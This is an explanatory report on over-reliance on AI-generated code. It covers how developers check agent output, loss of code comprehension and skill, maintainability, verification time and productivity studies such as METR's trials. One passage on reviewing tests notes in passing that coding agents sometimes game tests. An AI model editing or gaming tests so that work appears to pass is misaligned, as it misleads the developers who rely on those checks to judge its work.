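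A less strictly worded question produced a much higher figure. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026), 89.8 percent of practitioners said they always or often verified generated code. More of them relied on manual review (78.1 percent) than on automated testing (46.0 percent).

Tricentis, which sells testing tools, claims in its *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026) that 60 percent of organisations "regularly ship untested code into production". The figure covers all code, including code that people wrote, and the report doesn't print the question behind it. It comes from an April 2026 survey of 2,501 people, including senior executives and investors, who may not know what their teams tested.

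Respondents cited pressure from leadership to deliver faster (32 percent) and too much code to test (30 percent). In its press release, Tricentis (2026) attributes the second reason to the volume of "AI-generated code", a detail missing from the report. The 2025 figure was 63 percent, so the share fell slightly while, according to the company, AI use grew. The survey is better evidence that deadlines leave too little time for testing than that AI has made the problem worse.

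Sometimes an AI checks the generated code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 14 percent said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing generated code. People may also review the code in some of the organisations counted in the 47 percent. Where nobody does, an agent that misread the request when writing the code may misread it again when reviewing it.

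Sauce Labs (2026), a testing company, surveyed 400 American executives and engineering leaders and found that AI had generated more than a tenth of the production code at 83 percent of organisations. This figure measures how much generated code is in use, but it doesn't show whether that code was tested.

### Tests without reading, and reading without understanding

One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees defended never reading generated code, though this sounds like a clear case of over-reliance. The interviewee argued that the code could remain a "complete black box" if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, and if the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted.

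Under the definition, running tests counts as checking, and the share of errors the tests catch matters more than the developer's habits. For a program that converts dates between formats, good tests might catch nearly all errors, and reading the code could add little. But the shop's page for creating discount codes passed its tests while letting any customer create a code, so approving it unread would be over-reliance even with excellent tests of its ordinary functions. The developer could fix this by adding tests for misuse or having someone read only the code that controls access. The agent should also be unable to edit the tests, since agents sometimes game them.

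A reviewer can also read all the code and understand little of it. Another interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines all "looked legit". This engineer was conscientious and also worked constantly on the agent's instruction file.

Suppose the chance of an error in such a feature is 20 percent and a missed error costs eight hours. If reading the code takes the newcomer 30 minutes and catches a tenth of errors, it saves less than ten minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. That does not make it safe to release the feature unread. A colleague who knows Go might catch 80 percent of errors in 20 minutes, which would save about 77 minutes on average. Releasing the code after the newcomer's reading alone is therefore over-reliance, although that reading took longer than the colleague's would have.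 (How generated code affects people's understanding over time is a separate problem.)

### Is it always somebody else?

Developers often see over-reliance in other people. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, nearly 90 percent said they usually verified generated code, but 73.7 percent named over-dependence on AI tools as a problem. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss the burden of AI-assisted work, links unchecked, low-quality output to managers who require people to use AI. Such complaints often come from people who receive the bad code and can see the mistake but not the checking that preceded it. Even a sensible check might miss 20 percent of errors, so an error in released code does not prove that its author was careless.

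Both percentages can be accurate. If one developer in ten seldom checks, many colleagues will come across the results. "Over-dependence" may also mean being unable to work without the tool, a problem that even developers who check carefully could report having. Some developers do admit to checking too little. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, though the statement included an excuse that probably made it easier to agree. One interviewee in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* occasionally pushed generated code without adequate review.

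Studies of behaviour have had mixed results. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers treated suggestions as drafts, changed them and often looked for confirmation elsewhere. People may check more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, but many of the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' security experiment still missed things.

What prompts people to check AI output more closely may matter as much as how often they check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites a study that observed 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first checked what the tool had done and, when something looked wrong, checked whether the result made sense. Code that is almost right gives reviewers little reason to make that second check.

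Records of ordinary work aren't affected by a researcher's presence, but they are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's data on millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted it more often. The approval data suggest that experienced users rely on the agent more, though their interruptions suggest that they also supervise it more actively. Identifying over-reliance would also require records of which errors these users missed and the consequences of those errors.

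## Weaker understanding, weaker skills and code that is hard to maintain

A team that catches every faulty change can still be worse off after a year of using AI. Its developers may no longer know how their program works, their programming skills may have weakened, or the code may have become harder to change. These problems have different causes and need different remedies, though developers often mention them together.

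### Three losses at the online shop

Code comprehension is a person's ability to explain what a piece of code does and predict the effect of changing it. Skill is more general and includes writing code, as well as reading and debugging unfamiliar code. Maintainability, or how easy the code is to work with later, is a property of the code.

Suppose the online shop has repaired its discount function, so that customers can use only one code per order. Six months later, the marketing team wants to let customers combine a code with free delivery. The change could go badly for any of these reasons:

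| What is missing | What is still in good order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The developer is skilled and the code is short and tidy | The developer approved the function without studying it, and has to read it from scratch to find out whether the change is safe |
| Skill | The developer can explain every line and the code is tidy | After six months of delegating, the developer can't write the change alone and has to wait when the agent is unavailable |
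| Maintainability | The developer is skilled and knows the code well | The one-code rule appears separately in the checkout, the refunds, the emails and the sales report, so the developer has to change four copies |

An hour of reading would restore the developer's understanding of the code, but regaining the skill would take months of practice, and the four copies need rewriting. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If an agent merges the four copies into one, the code becomes easier to maintain, but the developer's knowledge of it is out of date.

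### How well people understand code they did not write

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only the snippets of it shown in the questions.

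The table gives the average scores. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
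| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The largest effect was on how well the agent users recognised their own code, where they scored close to the 50 percent that guessing between two snippets would give. This is the least worrying result, because people have little reason to remember the exact form of code they never typed. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious. However, the agent users were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is what a developer most needs to do when maintaining a program. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents understand how their website behaves without knowing the code behind it.

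The students then had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this, and those who had earlier used the agent did about as well as the others. According to the researchers' statistical model, starting with more complete code helped them about as much as understanding less of it held them back.

Agent users who made little effort tended to understand less. Those who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65 percent on the questions, compared with 74 percent for those who first translated the requirements into technical terms, though the groups overlap because almost everyone pasted at least once. Six students let the agent's edits through by sending the next prompt, and averaged 62 percent. Seven who accepted the edits file by file averaged 78 percent, which was still below the chatbot group's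 average. These seven had also done better on a web programming test at the start, so their care may not explain why they scored higher than the other six.

Students recognised that the agent weakened their understanding but still preferred it. When asked what they would like to use for new tasks, the chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One agent user rarely reviewed the code, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

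A student sample can't show how large the gap would be among professionals. These students took part for extra course credit, built a game that nobody would use, and mostly did not expect to extend it. Professionals who may have to repair their code later have a much better reason to read it. Expectations can matter a great deal. In earlier psychology experiments, people who handed part of a task to a tool remembered less afterwards, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew that a memory test was coming. The study also had no equivalent of the colleagues professionals can ask or the deadlines they have to meet. In both groups, students with more background knowledge understood their code better, so professionals might score higher overall but still lose as much understanding by using an agent.

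*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), published in November, reports an experiment with 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted errors in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

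| Code | Planted errors found | Adjusted time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants understood the code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. They averaged 14.5 minutes per task with the assistant and almost 25 without it. Checking the AI-assisted code later took them only half a minute longer.

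The errors participants missed could take up more time than that extra half-minute of checking. With four planted errors, detection rates of 88.5 and 80 percent mean finding 3.54 and 3.2 errors on average, so participants missed about 0.34 more errors in the AI-assisted code. Using the assistant saved 610 seconds of writing and added 30 seconds of checking, for a net saving of 580 seconds. Dividing 580 by 0.34 gives about 1,700 seconds, so the saving disappears if each additional missed error later takes more than about 28 minutes to deal with. Real code seldom gets four new errors at once, so this break-even time would usually be longer.

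The experiment may have partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. They did the whole experiment in one session. Six months later, they might have forgotten both programs, which would narrow the gap, or they might still remember why they had designed the handwritten one that way.

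Participants whose final code came mostly from the assistant, and who had copied the task description into their prompts, took longer to find errors. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. Another mistook the unseen program, which was also AI-generated, for human work and cited it as an example of why he or she believed code written by people was easier to understand.

The remaining evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. In another, with 15 people, Copilot helped participants complete tasks in an existing program but did not improve their understanding of it. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

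### Cognitive debt

Developers increasingly call a lack of understanding of their software "cognitive debt". The term builds on "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 as a metaphor for shortcuts that save time at first but slow down later work. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used "cognitive debt" in a study of essay writing, in which people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. That meaning concerns an individual's mental engagement and has little to do with whether a team understands its software.

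In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), the software researcher Storey applied the term "cognitive debt" to software teams, using it to mean the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its program. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programmers not only write code but also build a "theory" of how their system works and why. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which is in the code, and from "intent debt", the absence of any written record of the program's goals and the reasons for its design.

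Storey describes a student team that had been building a product quickly for an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking other parts of the program. The students blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. A team in this position might spend weeks tidying its code without solving the main problem.

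*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt more broadly, as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, a developer who knows nothing about a throwaway script has no debt, because nobody will need to change it, but the developer would have a debt if the script became part of the checkout.

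Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Several described cognitive debt as hard to notice until someone has to change the program or repair a failure, because the program works and its tests pass. One writer contrasted a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Some writers thought AI had merely amplified an old human problem. The researchers searched for "cognitive debt" and similar phrases, so their sources show what practitioners who worry about it mean by the term, but not how many are worried. They also don't report how often each complaint came up.

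Suggested remedies include never generating more code than one can review in a sitting, and having an agent quiz developers before it lets them save a change. Another writer recommends that every three months the team pick out AI-written files that change often and check whether two engineers can explain each one. The review doesn't test whether these proposals work. Storey warns against having AI write the explanations too, because the team could end up with good documentation that nobody has thought through.

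### Learning a new skill with AI

Losing the ability to study programs would be much harder to repair than understanding too little of one program, which a developer can fix by studying it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best experiment on skill. Shen was a research fellow at Anthropic and Tamkin works there, so the company published a result that does not obviously help it sell coding tools.

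The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, with an effect size of 0.738 (*p* = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

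AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their requests. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Some participants who used AI still learned a lot. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
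|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

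People who asked questions to understand the code learned far more than those who handed the work to the assistant. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, so spending more time did not help by itself. The table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and a curious person might both ask more questions and learn more anyway. The best result also comes from only two people.

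These patterns may explain why developers disagree about whether AI helps them learn. An assistant can help someone who wants to learn, but it can just as easily do the work for them. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), 119 survey respondents reported using AI to learn new technologies, including some experienced developers. But a high proportion found new technologies harder to learn that way, and some complained that the answers lacked detail.

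### Do experienced developers lose their skills?

In the trial, people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including among those who had been programming for seven years or more. This suggests that experience does not protect people from learning less about a new library when they use AI. But the trial tested how well people learn something new in about an hour, so it provides little evidence on whether they lose skills they already have, such as whether an experienced developer who uses agents for a year becomes worse at debugging.

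None of these experiments followed experienced developers for months and tested their skills without AI at the start and the end. Such a study would need a comparison group that kept programming by hand, which could be hard to recruit because METR has found that many developers now refuse to work without AI. Even in short studies, some participants don't stick to their assigned group. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Work records can't replace such a study, because they show what developers produced with AI, not what they could do without it.

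The remaining evidence is mostly self-reported. Five of the eight professionals in DORA's interviews worried about losing their coding ability, and a fifth of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they had become less confident in their own problem-solving. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean lower skill, since a developer who watches an agent solve a problem in a minute may feel less capable without having forgotten anything.

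Some developers try to protect their skills and understanding by sometimes working without AI. In the survey of agent users by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Seven participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues avoided generating code in hobby projects or when learning something new. These habits may help them, but they also make surveys harder to interpret, because the developers who worry most about losing their skills may be the ones who practise most.

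Oertel and colleagues cite a study from outside programming that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory. The comparison is only suggestive, because developers who use an agent still have to describe the task and judge the result, which is less passive than following directions.

Some lost skills matter more than others. A developer who forgets the exact form of a command can easily look it up or ask an agent, but one who can no longer work out why a program fails has lost the ability to supervise the agent. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction and expect remembering syntax to become less important than reading code, debugging it and understanding its concepts. If these abilities do decline with disuse, developers would become worse at catching an agent's mistakes and might not notice, because the mistakes they missed would not cause them trouble until later.

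### Is the code itself getting worse?

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of agent users said they had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. The question didn't cover how often they noticed this, and it combined three complaints, so one respondent may have been thinking of a few needless comments and another of an unmanageable program. Software usually becomes more complex as it grows, with or without AI, so the result can't show how much of the change agents caused.

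Professionals at companies with older and larger programs have similar worries. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reports on two workshops with 15 participants from seven organisations. Apart from whether the code worked, participants cared most about whether people could read and maintain it. One organisation was especially concerned about large programs with parts 10 to 15 years old, because the models did not take in enough of the surrounding code. Another found small pieces of generated code acceptable but larger systems hard to read and maintain.

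The project's researchers may have biased the workshop results, since three of the 15 participants were researchers on the project and each workshop opened with a presentation of their findings from the research literature. Participants also suggested that people may hold generated code to a higher standard than human code. The studies that Sun and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Human code was easier to read and followed coding standards better in some studies, while generated code was better structured and documented in others, particularly for simple tasks.

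In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) measured the code of 806 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor. They identified these projects by the Cursor settings file each had added, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared their changes over time with those in 1,380 matched projects that had not added one. If the adopting projects would otherwise have developed like the others, any additional change is an effect of Cursor.

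In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain had disappeared after two months. The decline in quality lasted, with code complexity rising by 41 percent and warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rising by 30 percent. A further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down.

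A larger program naturally has more warnings and more complicated parts, so some of the increase may reflect the extra code. But complexity still rose significantly when He and colleagues accounted for how fast the projects were developing. They also measured duplicated code, such as the shop's four copies of the one-code rule, but reported no increase in it in their summary of the main results. The study therefore supports complaints about complexity better than those about duplication.

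The comparison has weaknesses. Teams choose when to adopt Cursor and might do so because they are about to add a large, complicated feature. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and the models dated from 2024 and early 2025. The other group may also have used AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, tested maintainability more directly and found no such decline. New participants, working without AI, extended programs that others had written, some with AI assistants. Whether the original developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the work took or to the quality of the result.

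This experiment is good evidence that a single piece of AI-assisted code isn't necessarily harder to work with. It randomly assigned the work and tested real changes by professionals, while He and colleagues had to infer the difficulty mainly from features of the code. But it did not follow a project through hundreds of changes, and the researchers left code bloat and cognitive debt for future studies. Both results could hold if each generated change is acceptable on its own and problems arise as the changes accumulate. This would also fit the workshop participants' experience of having trouble with large systems but not with small pieces.

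For example, an agent asked to add a discount field might write a new function for rounding prices because it has not found the existing one. The new function is clear, correct and easy for a stranger to extend. But after 20 such requests, the shop's code might have six ways of rounding a price, and two of them might disagree by a penny.

Poor code and poor understanding may also reinforce each other. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) suggests that scientists who rely on AI may understand their programs less, which could lead to worse code that is harder still to understand. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users with shorter programs understood them better, which fits one part of the hypothesis. The agent users' main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, partly because the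 agent users had completed more of the task.

### The comparison with compilers and colleagues

Many developers think these worries are exaggerated because programmers have always relied on code they have not read. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Programmers routinely use code they have not read, such as a compiler's output, published libraries and their colleagues' work.
2. This is safe because they can trust what the code does without knowing how it does it.
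3. They can trust generated code in the same way.
4. They therefore do not need to understand generated code.

Hardly anyone reads the processor instructions that a compiler produces from their code. Storey points out that no single person has ever needed to understand a whole system, and that long before ChatGPT, developers copied solutions from the internet without fully understanding them.

However, people trust unread code for different reasons. A programming language has rules that determine what each line means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. A popular library has documentation, maintainers and thousands of other users who report its faults. A colleague can explain why their code works as it does, and will probably still be there to fix it.

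Generated code differs most from a compiler's output. If a line of code takes 20 percent off a price, a correct compiler has to produce instructions that take 20 percent off. A request to "let customers enter discount codes" leaves many decisions open, including whether customers can combine two codes. The agent has to make these decisions and may make them differently in another run. Coding agents also make far more mistakes than established compilers, as the studies of almost-right code show.

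When a compiled program needs to change, developers edit the source code and run the compiler again, so they never have to maintain the processor instructions it produces. With an agent, they usually keep the generated code but don't keep the request. The generated code is then the only full description of what the program does, so someone has to be able to understand and change it.

Some developers want to maintain a detailed specification instead and have an agent rewrite the code whenever the specification changes. Generated code would then be more like a compiler's output, provided that the specification covered every behaviour that mattered and automatic checks enforced it. The shop's specification would have to state how discount codes interact with refunds, free delivery and each other. To write that, the developer would need much of the understanding they had hoped to do without.

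The comparison with colleagues is more convincing, because people also work from vague requests and make mistakes. Oertel and colleagues' experiment gives it some support. Participants found a larger share of the planted errors, and found them faster, in code they had produced with AI than in code they had never seen, so a developer may know a generated program better than one a colleague wrote. But participants could not ask anyone about the unseen code, and being able to ask questions is one of the main advantages of having a colleague.

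An agent can answer questions about a past decision, but it may no longer have the information that led to it. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review noted that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues who remember, while the knowledge in an agent's session disappears when the session ends. Teams can reduce this problem by saving the session or recording the reasons for a change. Otherwise, an agent asked six months later can only infer a plausible reason from the code, and it may not be the real one.

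Developers have also been able to use colleagues' code safely without reading it, partly because at least the author understood it. When the author has generated the code and barely looked at it, colleagues who assume the author understands it are mistaken. The shop could have five developers who each wrongly assume that one of the others knows how the checkout works.

A team can treat generated code like a good software library if the code does one clearly defined job, has thorough tests and rarely changes. The team then needs to know what the code accepts and returns, and can ignore the rest. The comparison is weaker for new code that only one company uses, because no outside users will find its faults.

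The argument therefore shows only that not everyone has to read every line, and a team may still need someone who understands the code. Storey describes a stronger version, which compares developers to managers, who have always had to trust their teams. But a manager can usually find someone on the team who understands the work. Agents would have to fill that role by explaining old decisions correctly, repairing their own mistakes and maintaining the program for years.

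Better agents make this more plausible, and if they did nearly all the maintenance, it would matter less whether people found the code easy to read. Code quality would still matter if agents also struggle with poor code, as research cited by Storey suggests. People would also have to know what the program was supposed to do. An agent could maintain the discount function perfectly for years but leave an outdated rule in place if nobody told it that the marketing team had changed its mind about combining codes.

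## Time saved in writing and spent in checking

Someone has to understand generated code well enough to approve it, and that takes time. Many professionals complain that AI tools shift work from writing code to checking it, and often to a different person. Suppose a developer at the online shop has an agent build a returns page in ten minutes, and the colleague who reviews it needs half an hour to understand it. The developer would correctly report a large time saving, and the colleague would correctly report a heavier workload. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76 percent of developers cannot verify AI-written code fast enough, though Sonar sells software that checks code.

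### Verification cost

Verification effort is the time and work people spend checking whether code does what it should. It includes reading the code, running it, testing unusual cases and asking what the author intended, but not fixing any faults found. Handwritten code needs verification too, but its author does much of it while writing. A developer who has generated the code starts checking it with less knowledge of why each line is there.

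Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With a tool, the developer spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 minutes checking the result, then another 50 minutes repairing it if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, the average time with the tool is

5 + 15 + 50*p* = 20 + 50*p* minutes.

This is less than 60 minutes unless the output is wrong more than 80 percent of the time. If the code is unfamiliar and takes 35 minutes to check, the average becomes 40 + 50*p* and the limit falls to 40 percent. Every extra minute of checking lowers the limit by two percentage points:

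| Time to check | Tool saves time if output is wrong less than | Average time if 30% of output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% of the time | 35 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 40% of the time | 55 minutes |
| 55 minutes | Never saves time | 75 minutes |

The time saved also depends on the developer's own speed. An expert who could write the code in 30 minutes and repair the AI's output in 25 would save time only if that output were wrong less than 40 percent of the time, even with a 15-minute check. This estimate leaves out the harm from any errors that the check misses.

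The average time saved can differ a lot from the time saved on a typical task. With a 15-minute check and a 30 percent error rate, seven tasks in ten take 20 minutes each and the other three take 70 minutes each. A developer who remembers the typical task would say that the tool cuts the time by two-thirds, but the average saving is about 42 percent.

The calculation changes again when the writer and the checker are different people. Suppose a developer used to spend 60 minutes on a change and a colleague spent 10 minutes reviewing it. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes and the colleague 30, because neither of them wrote the code. The total time per change falls from 70 minutes to 40, but the reviewer's share triples. One reviewer could previously keep up with six developers. Now a single developer can produce six changes an hour, which is enough to keep three reviewers busy.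 Changes will pile up unless the team reviews them less carefully, moves people from writing to reviewing, or produces fewer of them.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the net effect on working time, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used tools from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

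Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their time, including any spent on corrections that reviewers asked for. When AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it, and most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

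The developers' tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists estimating 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, which is substantial but too little to explain the whole slowdown, especially as the developers also spent less time writing code. Waiting took another 4 percent, and screens were idle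 somewhat more often. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew more about, which fits the example of the expert who has less writing time to save. Developers also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings and consider it compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

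### What the 2026 follow-up changed

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the original ten (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new developers (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence that AI saved time.

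METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI were often missing from the experiment. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some participants said the quality of their work also differed depending on whether they used AI, which a comparison of times does not measure.

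The follow-up therefore shows that the 19 percent slowdown does not describe later tools well, but it does not give a reliable new figure. METR is considering other designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay for developers and experiments in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none.

In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures the difference between the two models, not the time saved compared with working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a developer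 can check much of the result by timing the script.

### From more code to more software

A company gains little from faster coding if the code then waits in a queue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers in a same-year comparison group might have been using AI privately.

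Adopting all three generations raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 180 percent. The increase shrank at each stage closer to the user:

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 |

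The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

The release count may understate the gain, since one release can contain many more improvements than another. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it does not measure quality directly. The matching reduces the risk that the gain only reflects developers adopting AI at the start of a busy period. The researchers also found no sign that adopters' activity was diverging from the comparison group's before they adopted AI, but they did not assign the tools at random.

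One way to judge quality is to count the changes that a company later reverts, or undoes. Suppose a company tells its developers to double their output with AI, pull requests per developer double, and the share reverted does not rise. That would be evidence that more output doesn't have to mean lower quality, but if the share stayed the same, the number of reverts would still double. Counting reverts also misses code that is hard to maintain and many almost-right results, because somebody has to notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. And developers with a target for pull requests have a reason to split their work into more of them.

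*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how extra code affects review. It uses work records from 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After a company adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Reviews then took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions.

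Chen and Stratton counted completed items in companies' task-tracking systems and found a small increase after the companies adopted agents, though it could be due to chance. Their results rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. They also found no sign that the average task had become larger, which could have hidden a gain. These results are averages over whole companies, including employees who never used the agents, so a committed user might have gained much more.

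Google's DORA programme measures software delivery with surveys. Its 2025 report linked greater use of AI to higher throughput (teams delivered changes to users faster) but also to greater instability (more of those changes failed or needed urgent repair). For example, if an online shop went from 20 deployments a month to 40 while its failure rate rose from 5 to 10 percent, its failures would rise from one a month to four. The report's findings are correlations between survey answers, so they cannot show that AI caused either change.

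### How the results fit together

These studies measure different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. METR timed experts on set tasks in code they knew well, using tools from early 2025. The other studies counted output at different stages, and output can rise sharply at one stage but barely change at the next.

A blog post about Demirer and colleagues' paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *P* of the work becomes *S* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

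total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *P*) + *P*/*S*).

A 2025 survey by the research firm IDC found that developers spent 16 percent of their time writing code. If AI made that part three times as fast, developers would work about 1.12 times as fast overall (1 / (0.84 + 0.16/3)). Even if coding were instant, they would work only about 1.19 times as fast. Tools that also help with testing or finding information could save more time, but extra review would reduce the gain.

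Demirer and colleagues estimate how far extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. A value of zero means that one input cannot replace the other at all, and their estimate is 0.25, which is low. For illustration, let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort available to review it, both starting at 1 and equally important. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

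output = 1 / ∛(½/*A*³ + ½/*H*³).

By one estimate, doubling the amount of code while review effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Doubling both code and review effort doubles output, so a team with limited review capacity can gain more from an extra hour of review than from a better code generator. However, the estimate describes past tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that researchers expect AI to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves.

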